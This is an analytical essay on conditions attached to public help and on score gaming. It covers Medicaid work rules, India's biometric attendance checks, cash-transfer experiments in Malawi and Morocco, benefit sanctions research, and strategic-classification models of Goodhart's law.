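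In June 2026 CMS estimated that 2.3 million people nationally would lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projected that between 4.9 million and 10.1 million would lose it in 2028. The upper figure is about half of everyone enrolled through the expansion, and losses would reach it only if a rate like Nebraska's 7% recurred over many renewals. Nebraska's leniency and the Urban Institute's assumptions about other states probably explain part of the difference.

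### The case for the rule

Supporters believe the requirement will move people into work and out of poverty. Gonshorowski told Tradeoffs that it was a chance to "reach out a hand to our membership". According to the Alliance Times-Herald's *Gov. Pillen, Dr. Oz Announce Nebraska is First in the Nation*, Steve Corsi, who runs the state's health department, argued that employment brings financial stability and personal growth and would help small businesses find workers. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work rules to save the federal government $317 billion and to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

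Supporters also think the burden is small. Johnson, a leading supporter, said "I'm not buying it" when asked about people who might struggle with the requirement (ABC News, 2026). Nebraska's figures partly support this view because most members passed and many of them never had to send a document.

The people who passed without effort were mostly working or exempt already. ABC News cites a KFF estimate that about two-thirds of non-elderly, non-disabled adults on Medicaid in Nebraska work or study. The only new thing the rule requires of these people is proof. Any rise in employment has to come from the minority who could work but don't, and the state's figures don't show whether any of them found a job.

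As with withdrawn CPAP machines, some of the savings would come from cutting off people who qualify. A supporter who wants coverage taken from people who refuse to work has no reason to want it taken from a working person who misses a letter. Brillman accepts this when arguing for the use of existing data.

### The option to wait until July 2027

On 13 November 2026 CMS told states that they need not remove anyone for failing the work rule until 1 July 2027. The requirement still begins in January. States that accept the delay must assess whether people comply, but they will not refuse or end coverage solely because someone does not. In a letter to state officials, CMS acknowledged "impediments to successful launches at scale".

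States have until 11 December to decide whether to use the extra time, and by the end of November about a dozen had said they would. Delaware later confirmed that it would not enforce the rule until the following July (Stonesifer, 2026, *Delaware offers 6-month reprieve from new Medicaid work requirements*). Iowa, which planned to start on 1 December, declined the extra time. Montana had already begun in July, and Arkansas began what it calls a "soft launch" the same month.

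Kathy Hempstead of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, expects the delay to reduce losses caused by administrative failures. The delay could also answer the question that Nebraska's data leave open. A state that assesses people without dropping them will have a list of members who sent no proof but are still covered. It could phone a few hundred of them to ask whether they work, study or are ill, and learn whether they resemble group A or group B before anyone loses coverage.

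The rule may be changed or repealed. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and have promised to repeal it, though President Trump could veto a repeal.

### When the camera fails to recognise a worker

Medicaid members lose coverage when a record never arrives. Workers in India's rural jobs programme get a new record every day, but it can be wrong.

A learned face-matching model like the attendance app's scores how similar the day's photograph is to the reference photograph and accepts the match if the score is above a cut-off. It may accept an impostor, or it may reject the right person because of glare, dust, a cheap phone camera or a poor reference photograph. Raising the cut-off means fewer impostors are accepted but more of the right people are rejected.

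Suppose a district submits 1,000 attendance claims in a day, of which 50 are false. A loose cut-off rejects 30 of the false claims and five genuine ones. A strict cut-off rejects 45 false claims and 40 genuine ones. The strict cut-off therefore prevents 15 more false payments but denies 35 more people a day's pay. The district's records would list 85 rejected claims, and an official who assumed they were all fraudulent would think the strict cut-off had worked very well.

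When a worker's face fails to match several days in a row, as in The Wire's case of the man who failed on three consecutive days, the cause is more likely to be lasting than random. If one genuine match in 50 failed at random, only about eight workers in a million would fail on any given three days in a row. If the cause is lasting, such as a bad reference photograph, trying again the next morning will not help. The worker needs somebody to replace the photograph, or to record attendance in another way until then.

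The government had good reason to distrust its earlier records because it had found people misusing the app. A photograph of a group at a worksite does not prove that they are the people on the payroll. Matching each face makes it harder to claim wages for someone who was never there.

It does less against other kinds of fraud. A worker could pose for the photograph and go home, or an official could record more digging than anyone did. Manual checks, which the ministry ordered in 2025, can catch some of these cases and can also correct the app's wrongful rejections of workers. But they depend on the honesty of the person doing them, and a local official who helped fake the photographs could also approve them.

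The government's promise that nobody should lose work over a pending identity check ought to help workers who have not yet registered their faces, but it does not clearly help the man in The Wire's report, whose registration was already complete. The upgraded app that the minister launched in October 2026 is meant to be more secure, but tighter security could increase wrongful rejections unless the matching has also improved.

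India also uses biometric checks, including face recognition, when it distributes subsidised food. People can be wrongly rejected in a similar way, but they lose their household's food instead of a day's wage. A large family may be able to send someone else whose face or fingerprint the machine accepts, but an elderly person who lives alone cannot, and their fingerprints may be worn down by years of manual work.

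Here too, the check stops only some of the theft. It can prevent a shopkeeper from collecting grain in the name of a customer who never came. But if a customer passes the check and receives 20 kilograms while the shopkeeper records 25, the biometric record will show a genuine sale.

An Indian worker wrongly rejected by the attendance app also has less evidence for an appeal than a Medicaid member in Nebraska, who can still produce last month's payslip after missing a letter. Unless a supervisor or co-worker vouches for the worker, the failed match may be the only record that they were at the site that day.

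## Does attaching a condition work better than offering help without one?

A condition could do more harm than good even if an agency kept perfect records and nobody who met the condition lost help. Some people will fail it, and they may need the help more than the people who pass. Judging a condition requires separating its effect from the effect of the help itself. The cleanest way is an experiment that offers one group help with a condition, another group the same help without one, and a third group nothing.

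### Cash for schoolgirls in Malawi

In *Cash or Condition?*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011) describe what they believe was the first experiment to compare cash offered with a condition and cash offered without one. It ran in 2008 and 2009 in Zomba, a district of southern Malawi, and covered 2,284 unmarried girls and young women aged 13 to 22 who were at school when it began. The researchers chose at random which areas would get which offer. Of the participants, 506 were offered cash if they attended school, 283 were offered cash with no condition, and 1,495 were offered nothing.

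Households received about $10 a month on average, nearly a tenth of average household consumption. The money was split between the girl and her parents. In the conditional group, programme staff checked attendance every month and withheld the next payment from any girl who had missed more than 20% of school days. Payments resumed if her attendance recovered. Girls in the unconditional group only had to come and collect the money.

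| Compared with no cash | Cash tied to attendance | Cash without a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping out of school | Lower | Lower, but by only 43% as much |
| English reading score | 0.14 standard deviations higher | No clear change |
| Ever married by 2010 (18% with no cash) | No clear change | 7.9 points lower |
| Ever pregnant by 2010 (about 25% with no cash) | No clear change | 6.7 points lower |

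The schooling result depends on whom the researchers asked. According to the girls, unconditional cash kept more of them enrolled than conditional cash did. Their teachers' answers showed the opposite, and school registers supported the teachers. In the group that received no cash, 17% of the girls who said they were enrolled in one term of 2009 had not attended at all that term. Girls who received unconditional cash overstated their enrollment just as often, while girls who received conditional cash, whose attendance was checked by staff, did so less than half as often.

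### Why girls who left school did better without the condition

At the follow-up survey, about 1% of the girls still in school were married, compared with roughly half of those who had left school in the no-cash and conditional groups. The condition could therefore reduce marriage only by keeping girls in school. It kept about six more girls in every 100 in school, and if half of them would otherwise have married, there would be three fewer marriages per 100 girls. The actual difference was about that size, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

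Unconditional cash worked differently. About 40% of the girls in that group had left school by the follow-up survey, but they had not lost their payments by leaving. Their marriage rate was more than 20 percentage points lower than that of girls who had left school in the other groups, which is enough to account for about eight fewer marriages per 100 girls in the group as a whole. Each extra dollar a month offered to parents in this group lowered a girl's chance of marrying by 1.7 percentage points, so money was probably one reason parents married their daughters early.

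The comparison among girls who left is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because the type of offer may have affected which girls left. But the overall fall in marriage and pregnancy comes from comparing whole groups that the researchers formed at random.

Baird and colleagues also estimate that of every 100 girls, about 61 would stay in school with unconditional cash, eight more would stay only if the cash depended on it, and 31 would leave either way. The condition therefore keeps eight more girls in school but stops paying the 31 who leave, who are the most likely to marry and have children early.

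The condition was nevertheless a cheap way to raise enrolment. The smallest conditional offer, $5 a month per household, raised enrolment as much as larger ones did. Without the condition, parents would have needed about $5 a month more to come close to the same enrolment. The conditional group's higher enrolment continued into the term after payments stopped, unlike the careful driving of monitored motorists, which faded once the device was removed. In the unconditional group, enrolment fell back to the level of girls who had received nothing.

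The results also depended on age. The condition's advantage in English appeared only among girls under 16, while unconditional cash prevented more marriages and pregnancies among those aged 16 or over. A government therefore has a much better case for an attendance rule when it is paying for 13-year-olds than when it is paying for 18-year-olds.

### Cash labelled for education in Morocco

Many girls in the unconditional group in Malawi had friends whose attendance staff were checking, and they still understood that the programme was meant to support education. Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues (2015) tested how much a message like this can achieve when a government deliberately attaches it to cash, in *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?*.

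Morocco's education ministry made small payments, worth about 5% of a household's spending, to parents in poor rural areas. Of the 318 school districts in the final sample, 59 received nothing. In 179, parents lost a month's payment for any child who missed school more than four times that month. In the other 80, the money came with no attendance requirement, but parents had to register each child with the headmaster at the school, and the program's flyers showed pupils at their desks.

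Over two years, this labelled cash cut the dropout rate by 76% and, among children who had already left school, raised the rate of re-enrolment by 82%. Adding the condition did not improve these results and, if anything, made the programme less effective, particularly for children who had dropped out or were least likely to stay. Parents in all the groups that received money came to think more highly of education, apparently because they took the government's programme as a sign that schooling was worthwhile.

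However, the experiment is a poor test of whether a threat works when people understand it. In the first year, about half of parents thought the money depended on attendance, whether or not it did. By the second year, most parents in both groups thought it did not, probably because few children had missed enough school to lose a payment. On surprise visits, the researchers found 95% of enrolled children present, so the condition had little room to improve attendance. The results do establish that a large gain in schooling is possible without a threat.

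Labelled cash was also cheap. An extra year of schooling cost about $89 in transfers and $10 in administration, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study. Enforcing the condition took more work, since headmasters had to report absences and officials had to enter them into a database, which delayed the early payments. Software that collected attendance automatically would remove much of that work, and with it one of the practical arguments against conditions.

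Conditions do not always fail the children who are hardest to reach. Benhassine and colleagues cite an experiment in Burkina Faso that found no significant overall difference between conditional and unconditional cash, but the condition seemed to do more for girls and for children who were not yet at school.

The Malawi and Morocco experiments are relevant to machine-checked conditions because they used the same parts: a compliance metric (days attended), a threshold and a loss for falling below it. Neither tested AI or any other automated decision. In Malawi, the attendance records were accurate. When staff made unannounced roll calls, the register matched the pupils present in every school but one. A better sensor would not have helped the 31 girls in every 100 who were going to leave, because the register was already accurate about them.

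### Do benefit sanctions get people into work?

A sanction cuts the benefit of someone who misses a requirement such as an appointment or a job application. Economists expect the person who loses money to look harder for a job and accept a lower wage, and they expect other claimants to do more to avoid the same loss. Most research measures only what happens to people after a sanction, because it is easier to compare them with claimants who were not sanctioned than to find similar people who face no threat of one.

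European studies mostly find that sanctions get people into work faster. In the working paper *How Effective are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?*, Arni, Lalive and van Ours (2009) cite two Dutch papers in which a sanction doubled the rate at which people found jobs, and a Danish one in which people left unemployment more than 50% faster. Their own data cover almost 24,000 spells of unemployment in Switzerland, where a caseworker's report triggers a warning letter and the job seeker has about two weeks to explain before officials decide on a sanction. About 20% received a warning and 8% lost benefits.

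Swiss job seekers found work faster after a warning that their benefits might be cut, and faster still after a cut. But warnings and cuts also made people more likely to leave the labour force, and those who took jobs after a cut earned less and kept the jobs for less time. Over two years, a person whose benefits had been cut was worse off by the equivalent of 30 days' full pay. Stricter monitoring may also have cost every unemployed person up to four days' pay, including those who were never sanctioned.

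*The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions* (Pattaro, Bailey and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 94 studies from high-income countries. It found that sanctions consistently raised employment, but worsened job quality and stability in the longer term and increased the number of people who stopped looking for work or otherwise ended up without a job. Studies also linked sanctions with hardship, poor health and, less firmly, child maltreatment. Few studies could establish cause, especially for these wider harms.

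The effects may also depend on what other support a person can get. In much of continental Europe, someone who loses unemployment insurance can claim a lower, means-tested benefit. Britain, Australia and the United States have only one tier of benefit, so a sanction there can leave people with no cash income.

### The UK government's own evaluation

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) finished a draft study of sanctions in 2020 and published it three years later, after the information regulator ordered its release. DWP's *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023) examined Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people, using claims from 2016 to 2019.

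| Outcome | Estimated effect of a sanction |
|---|---|
| Leaving Universal Credit with earnings from an employer | 24% slower |
| Leaving Universal Credit with no such earnings | 86% faster |
| Moving into work, on or off Universal Credit | 3% slower |
| Monthly earnings over the next six months | £34 lower |

On these figures, sanctions mainly moved people off the benefit without moving them into a job, which contradicts the European finding that sanctions help people find work faster. People with a health condition did move into work 23% faster after a sanction, but they also left Universal Credit without earnings at more than double the usual rate. Sanctions may therefore have pushed some of them into work and others off the benefit with no earnings.

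There are good reasons to doubt the estimates. People who were later sanctioned earned an average of £162 a month before their claims, against £349 for everyone else. Afterwards, their earnings rose by £234, compared with £145 for the others. The £34 loss appears only after the statisticians adjust for age, benefit history and other differences, so its reliability depends on those adjustments. DWP acknowledges that its method fell short of the best academic standard on this point, which might also explain why its results differ from those in Europe.

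The department had held the study back because it thought the results would mislead. DWP's *Benefit sanctions evaluation context note* (2023) objects that the study left out deterrence, which affects every claimant who faces requirements. It cites randomised trials as evidence that conditions backed by sanctions help people into work, and a survey in which 72% of Universal Credit claimants agreed that the possibility of a sanction made them more likely to look for a job. The lack of evidence on deterrence is a serious gap. But those trials varied how often people had to sign on at a jobcentre, and more visits can bring more help as well as more scrutiny, so the trials do not isolate the effect of the threat the way the Malawi experiment isolated the effect of the attendance rule.

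Wright, Johnsen and Scullion concluded from their large independent study of British claimants that sanctions did not help people into work and pushed them deeper into poverty. Their conclusion goes further than that of the official evaluation.

Official policy has changed little since. In 2024 the government announced a shift from monitoring compliance towards personal support, according to *Sanctionable Failures* (2025), a critical report by the legal charity Public Law Project. But Webster (2026), who has tracked the official statistics every quarter, found no significant change to the sanctions regime by February 2026 and noted that the government had left sanctions out of its review of Universal Credit. When a member of the House of Lords asked for a recent assessment of whether sanctions lead to lasting work, the minister referred to the 2023 draft (Sherlock, *Social Security Benefits*,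 2025). In *Four principles for fair conditionality in the benefit system* (2026), published in November, the Institute for Employment Studies thinks the government is unlikely to abolish sanctions and argues about what form conditions should take.

### Who joins a workplace wellness programme

Many US employers set a gentler condition by rewarding staff who attend a health screening or finish a wellness course. In *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes*, Song and Baicker (2019) studied a warehouse retailer with about 33,000 employees at 160 sites, and randomly chose 20 sites to receive a wellness programme. After 18 months, employees at those sites were more likely than other employees to say they exercised regularly and managed their weight, but their blood pressure, cholesterol, medical spending and absences did not differ significantly.

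In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019), Jones, Molitor and Reif randomly varied both access to a programme and the size of the reward among nearly 5,000 University of Illinois employees. More people went for screening, but after more than two years the researchers found no significant effect on medical spending, productivity or how healthy people felt.

They also found that the people who joined were already healthier. In the year before the programme started, joiners had lower medical bills and better habits than those who stayed away. An employer that compared the two groups would conclude that the programme worked. It would also be paying rewards mostly to people who needed little help. If it recovered the cost through higher premiums for everyone else, its less healthy employees would be paying for those rewards.

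### A prediction that triggers a message

In *Catch me if you can*, Hauser, Greene and DeCelles (2025) tested a use of machine learning in which nobody lost a benefit. Unemployed people in New Mexico must report each week whether they have worked, and the state reduces their benefit by what they earned. A model scored each weekly claim from 1 to 100 for the risk that the person was hiding earnings.

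The researchers randomly assigned 9,833 claimants to see either no message or one of several messages whenever they reported no earnings. For example, some messages said that nearly everyone in the claimant's county reported accurately, and others said that the state verifies earnings. The researchers used the model's scores to find out where the messages made a difference, not to decide who saw a message during the experiment.

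Across all claimants, the messages raised the share of weekly claims that reported work by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Among claims scored 80 or above, the messages doubled that share, from 3.5% to 7.1%. They had no reliable effect at lower scores, so an agency could show them only to high-scoring claimants and lose little of their effect.

Hauser and colleagues estimate that high-scoring claimants reported an extra $23,011 in earnings over the three weeks, or about $4 per message shown. That would be about $400,000 a year if people did not learn to ignore the messages. Without audits, the researchers could not tell which claimants had been dishonest. Even in the high-risk group, about 93% of claims still reported no work after a message, and many of those were presumably true. An agency that stopped payments based on the score would have cut off honest people,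 who instead spent a few seconds reading a message.

A reminder can work without any prediction. In *Nudging Timely Wage Reporting*, Zhang, Hemmeter and colleagues sent letters reminding people on Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for poor people who are disabled or elderly, that they must report their wages. The letters increased reporting and saved roughly $5.91 for every dollar spent. Stressing the penalties made no systematic difference.

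Help can still go to the wrong people when predictions are used to direct it. Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies a forecast of how long each job seeker would be out of work, so that they could focus on those likely to be unemployed for a long time. The caseworkers instead did more for people who were forecast to find work soon, and those people left unemployment even faster.

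### When conditions help, and when they remove the people in most need

Attaching a condition to help benefits the people who comply only because of it and harms those who still fail to comply and lose the help. Let *m* and *n* be these two groups' shares of the population. If each person in the first group gains *g* and each person in the second is worse off by *h*, the condition works better than unconditional help when *mg* is greater than *nh*.

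In Malawi, the attendance rule kept about an extra 8% of girls at school, while about 31% lost payments, so the rule was worth having only if keeping one girl at school mattered about four times as much as one girl losing her payments. That weighting is defensible for a 13-year-old but harder to defend for older girls, who gained less from the rule and lost more. The comparison also leaves out the money saved, which could pay for more girls to join. Both shares were small in Morocco, where nearly all enrolled children already attended, and the condition mostly added paperwork.

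Sanctions are harder to judge, because nobody has a good estimate of *m*. It includes everyone who looks for work because of the threat, and studies of sanctioned people miss most of them. Opponents of Medicaid work rules who cite flat employment figures are in effect arguing that *m* is close to zero there. The sanctions research does suggest who makes up *n*. In *A review of benefit sanctions*, Griggs and Evans found that claimants with several barriers to work were more likely to lose benefit. Claimants in general, they found, rarely knew when a penalty could apply or how to reverse it, so the threat is less likely to have changed what they did before the money stopped.

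## What happens when the compliance score becomes the goal?

A condition on access rewards the recorded behaviour, which may differ from the outcome the institution wants. In Malawi the recorded behaviour was close to the intended outcome, because a girl had to come to school to be marked present. Other compliance metrics are easier to raise without doing anything useful. For example, a CPAP patient can log hours of use by wearing the mask while watching television, even though sleep apnoea only needs treating during sleep.

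### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart told a central banking conference in Australia that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart was discussing the new practice of setting targets for the money supply, and later called the line a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. A reference book quoted on a University of Cambridge web page explains the collapse by saying that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If a central bank restrains one kind of money, business can move to another. Goodhart's law is now better known in a more general form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

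The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more officials use a numerical indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test.

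Goodhart described how turning a measure into a target can make it less informative, and Campbell's law adds that it can also distort the activity being measured. A patient who logs hours while awake makes the record less informative. A job seeker who spends the day on hopeless applications to meet a quota does that too, and also loses a day of serious searching.

### How a score and its goal come apart

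Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways a measure can fail when it becomes a goal. The simplest, which they call regressional and consider unavoidable, can occur without any dishonesty. Any imperfect score contains some error, so an institution that selects people with high scores also selects for errors in their favour. Suppose that true performance and error both follow bell curves with the same spread. People who score 20 points above average would then perform, on average, only 10 points above it.

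In the extremal form, pressure to raise the score moves people into conditions where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Researchers linked CPAP hours to alertness by studying patients who mostly wore the mask to sleep, so the link is a poor guide to how alert patients will be if they wear it awake on the sofa to reach four hours. In the causal form, someone changes the score without affecting the goal, like a teacher who changes pupils' grades.

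The adversarial form matters most when access to services depends on a score, because it involves other people who have their own reasons to want a high score. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The faked attendance photographs in India's rural jobs programme are better documented.

### When faking a score pays

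Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) modelled this problem as a game in *Strategic Classification*. An institution publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person may then change the features the rule uses. Their example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. In the model, people change their features only if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes.

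Suppose a person scores 50 and needs 70 to keep a service. Really improving costs $40 a point, or $800, while only appearing to improve costs $10 a point, or $200. A poorer person with the same score has less free time and worse equipment, so really improving costs them $60 a point, or $1,200, and only appearing to improve costs $30 a point, or $600.

| Value of access | Person paying $40 or $10 a point | Person paying $60 or $30 a point |
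|---|---|---|
| $150 | Stays at 50, without access | Stays at 50, without access |
| $500 | Games the score and comes out $300 ahead | Stays at 50, without access |
| $1,000 | Games the score and comes out $800 ahead | Games the score and comes out $400 ahead |

When access is worth $1,000, the better-off person could afford real improvement and still gain $200, but gaming the score would cost $600 less. Raising the stakes further would not change that difference, because real and faked improvement earn the same access. An institution that responds to gaming by threatening to take away more will therefore get more gaming.

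Some people refuse to cheat, which the model can represent as a very high cost of faking. Someone who would rather lose $1,000 than fake a score, but could improve for $800, will really improve when access is worth $1,000. High stakes can therefore lead scrupulous people to improve. If access is worth only $500, the same person won't spend $800 to improve and loses access, while a neighbour willing to fake the score keeps it.

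### Making real effort the better choice

Hardt and colleagues judge a rule by how well it sorts people by their original features, so even a real improvement counts as an error in their model if it changes who gets in. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can lead people to choose real effort over gaming.

In their classroom example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of cheating on the test adds three points to the test score, an hour of copying adds three points to the homework score, and an hour of study adds two points to each. If only one score counts, cheating on it earns more per hour than studying. But if the teacher counts both equally, an hour of study earns four points and an hour of cheating or copying earns three, so a student who cares only about grades will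 study.

If an hour of study added only one point to each score, no weighting would work. The student could get the same two points from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and would have 20 minutes left to earn more. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the points that an hour of study adds to each score, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the points from an hour of cheating or copying, the teacher can induce students only to study if and only if

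*s*₁/*c*₁ + *s*₂/*c*₂ ≥ 1

They also prove that if some rule that never penalises a higher score can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

In the 50-to-70 example, gaming the score takes a quarter as much effort as real improvement. To make gaming take as much effort, the institution would need at least four measures that each require a separate fake and that all rise when a person really improves. Each extra measure also adds a record that an honest person could be missing. If each of four records independently goes missing 5% of the time, about 19% of honest people will be missing at least one.

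*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) makes the earlier analysis more realistic by extending it to pass-or-fail rules and to people who may not fully understand the rule or how their efforts affect it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) model people who misjudge how much weight a rule gives to each feature and so put too much effort into some and too little into others. Their user studies support the idea that people respond with such biases. An insurer that hides how it weights driving behaviour may therefore avoid the gaming it fears but also fail to get the improvement it wants.

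*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) counts people who really improve as correctly accepted. On several datasets, a rule that allowed for improvement made fewer errors than a standard rule or one designed only to resist gaming. But the model generated people's responses, so these results do not show what real applicants would do.

### A test of gaming in Kenya

For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a phone app modelled on those that digital lenders use to score borrowers, and ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They first paid participants to change particular habits, to learn how hard each one was to change. Participants found it easier to change the number of texts they sent than the number they received, and simple measures such as average call length were easier to manipulate than complex ones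 such as how much call length varied.

The researchers then offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Others could earn money by appearing to have other traits, such as intelligence. When participants knew the details of the rule, a standard learned model's predictions were 23% worse on average. The predictions of a model that gave less weight to easily changed habits were only about 8% worse.

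Hardt and colleagues argue against relying on secrecy to prevent gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. The Kenyan results suggest that an institution can publish its rule without losing much accuracy if the rule's designers expect gaming.

The experiment has two limits as a guide to welfare or health care. The model assumes that changing phone habits doesn't raise a person's income or intelligence, so it leaves out real improvement. The rewards were also small compared with a monthly benefit or medical insurance, and the 50-to-70 example suggests that people would go to more trouble for those. Björkegren and colleagues cite a case from Colombia with higher stakes. After local officials learned the formula that determined who qualified for a social programme,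 manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

### What stricter checks cost honest people

Auditing makes faking more expensive. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), an institution chooses both how often it detects a fake and what happens to anyone it catches. If *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is what a person loses by being caught and *R* is how much better faking is than the person's next-best option, an audit deters faking when

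*pL* ≥ *R*

In the 50-to-70 example with access worth $1,000, faking leaves the person $600 better off than real improvement. If being caught means only losing access, *L* is $1,000, and the institution must catch 60% of fakes to remove that advantage.

If access is worth $500, a 60% chance of detection also stops the faking, because *R* is $300 and *L* is $500. But real improvement costs $800, more than access is worth, so the person gives up and loses the service. A benefits agency would see fraud fall in both cases, even though people would have improved only in the first.

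Audits also flag honest people by mistake. Suppose this happens at a tenth of the rate at which audits catch fakes. At 60% detection, the institution wrongly flags 60 of every 1,000 honest people. Raising detection to 90% increases that to 90 without deterring anyone else, because the lower rate had already removed the incentive to fake. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's basic model, the best level of auditing is therefore the lowest one that deters gaming. Where people differ in how much they would lose if caught, it can be best to tolerate some gaming, because deterring the last few people isn't worth the extra auditing.

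The institution could instead audit less and punish more. If it adds a $1,000 fine to the loss of access, it needs to catch only 30% of fakes, and it wrongly flags 30 honest people per 1,000 instead of 60. Each of those people loses $2,000 instead of $1,000, so their total loss is still $60,000. But for someone without savings, losing $2,000 may be far more than twice as bad as losing $1,000. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm chooses milder penalties and more detection. A public agency has the same incentive as the firm if its budget leaves out the harm to people it wrongly penalises.

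### Who pays when the threshold rises

Instead of auditing, an institution can raise its threshold to cancel out the points it expects people to fake. Milli, Miller and colleagues, in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what this does to people who deserved to pass anyway. They define a rule's social burden as the average minimum cost that a qualified person must pay to be accepted:

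social burden = E[lowest cost of reaching an accepted score | qualified]

"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that, under fairly general assumptions about the effort or expense of changing one's score, any change of rule that makes the institution more accurate when people game also raises the social burden. This burden is the effort or expense that qualified people need to be accepted.

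Disadvantaged groups can bear more of this burden. Milli and colleagues consider groups whose qualified members look less qualified on paper, and groups that find it harder or more expensive to change their scores. In both cases, the gap in burden between groups widens as the institution makes its rule harder to game. They illustrate this with US credit score data.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that unequal faking costs also cause errors that no single threshold can remove. Suppose everyone with a true score of at least 50 deserves a service worth $300, and the institution sets its threshold at 70 to allow for faking. Better-off people who pay $10 for each faked point will buy up to 30 points, so they can pass with a true score of 40. Poorer people who pay $30 a point will buy at most 10, so they need a true score of 60.

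The institution therefore wrongly accepts better-off people whose true scores are in the 40s and wrongly rejects poorer people whose true scores are in the 50s. A threshold of 80 would exclude those better-off people, but poorer people would then need a true score of 70. A threshold of 60 would treat poorer people correctly but admit better-off people with true scores as low as 30.

Paying disadvantaged people to help them reach the threshold can work. But Hu and colleagues found cases in which the institution responds to its own subsidy with a new rule that benefits only itself and leaves both the subsidized group and the other group worse off. They do not claim that this is the usual result.

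The more gaming an institution expects, the higher it sets its threshold. Economists usually assume that everyone responds perfectly to the rule. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* proves that this assumption leads to extreme rules, with the highest social burden in a broad class of models. An agency that treats every claimant as a skilled cheat will set a threshold that many honest claimants cannot reach. Milli and colleagues recommend a compromise between ignoring gaming and resisting it as much as possible. Their example is disaster relief, where people in need may be unable to prove their need, but false claims use up scarce aid.

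### When the institution has a score of its own

Institutions can game scores too. A welfare agency might report the number of people it removed as a sign of success, and a contractor might do the same with the number of cases it closed. Removals are meant to show that the agency is catching people who break the rules, and closed cases that the contractor has helped people until they no longer need the service. But both numbers also rise when people give up on getting the service.

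An agency can face a choice like that of the person who scores 50. Suppose a proper investigation costs $200 and finds a breach in one case out of four, so each justified removal costs $800. A letter with a short deadline costs $2, and one person in ten fails to reply, so each removal costs $20. For the same money, the agency can record 40 times as many removals by sending letters. Most of the people removed this way could have complied with the rules and only failed to reply, but the total would count them the same as justified removals.

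Campbell gave examples from public offices. Employment office staff who were rated by the number of cases they handled conducted quick and ineffective interviews. Staff rated by the number of people they placed in jobs concentrated on the easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. In some police departments under pressure over the share of crimes they solved, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, according to one researcher, burglaries that someone else had committed.

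The UK's draft evaluation of sanctions found that they made claimants quicker to leave benefits without earnings and slower to leave for paid work. A manager judged by the number of closed cases could therefore have reported progress even though fewer people were leaving for a job.

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects depend on how strongly the proxy is optimised, and so are especially important for AI. An agency might use software to test thousands of versions of a letter and keep whichever one led to the most removals. A clerk who wrote a confusing letter and timed it to arrive just before a holiday would know its purpose, but the software could settle on the same letter without anyone having asked for either feature.

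### When pressure on a score does good

Scores can still be useful despite these problems. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes metrics as useful for measuring systems and motivating people, even though some distortion is unavoidable. Some metrics may track the outcome closely enough that raising the metric usually improves the outcome. In Jin and Vasserman's study, monitored drivers made 23% fewer claims, even though hard braking is an imperfect sign of bad driving. The insurer recorded claims separately from the driving score, so the improvement was not limited to the score.

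El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give this reply a mathematical basis. They prove that the effect of pushing a measure ever higher depends on how often it differs from the goal by a very large amount. The measure can remain a useful guide if such gaps are rare enough, but when they are more common, the highest scores increasingly come from the gaps, and raising the measure further becomes useless or even harmful.

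When the score is attendance at a supervised class, the gap between score and learning is unlikely to be huge, because even a daydreaming pupil hears some of the lesson. The gap can be much larger for a coaching app that counts completed lessons, since a member can finish them all and learn nothing. A pass mark also limits the pressure to inflate the score, because someone who needs 70 has no reason to fake 100.

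An institution that claims its metric is close enough to the outcome should be able to show that the outcome improved along with the score. Suppose that, before access depended on the score, people who scored ten points higher had five fewer hospital admissions per 1,000. The condition then raises the average score by ten points. If admissions fall by five per 1,000 compared with a similar group that faced no condition, the benefit matches what the earlier relationship predicted. If they fall by one, four fifths of the expected benefit is missing, either because people are gaming the score or because what it measures never had much effect on admissions.

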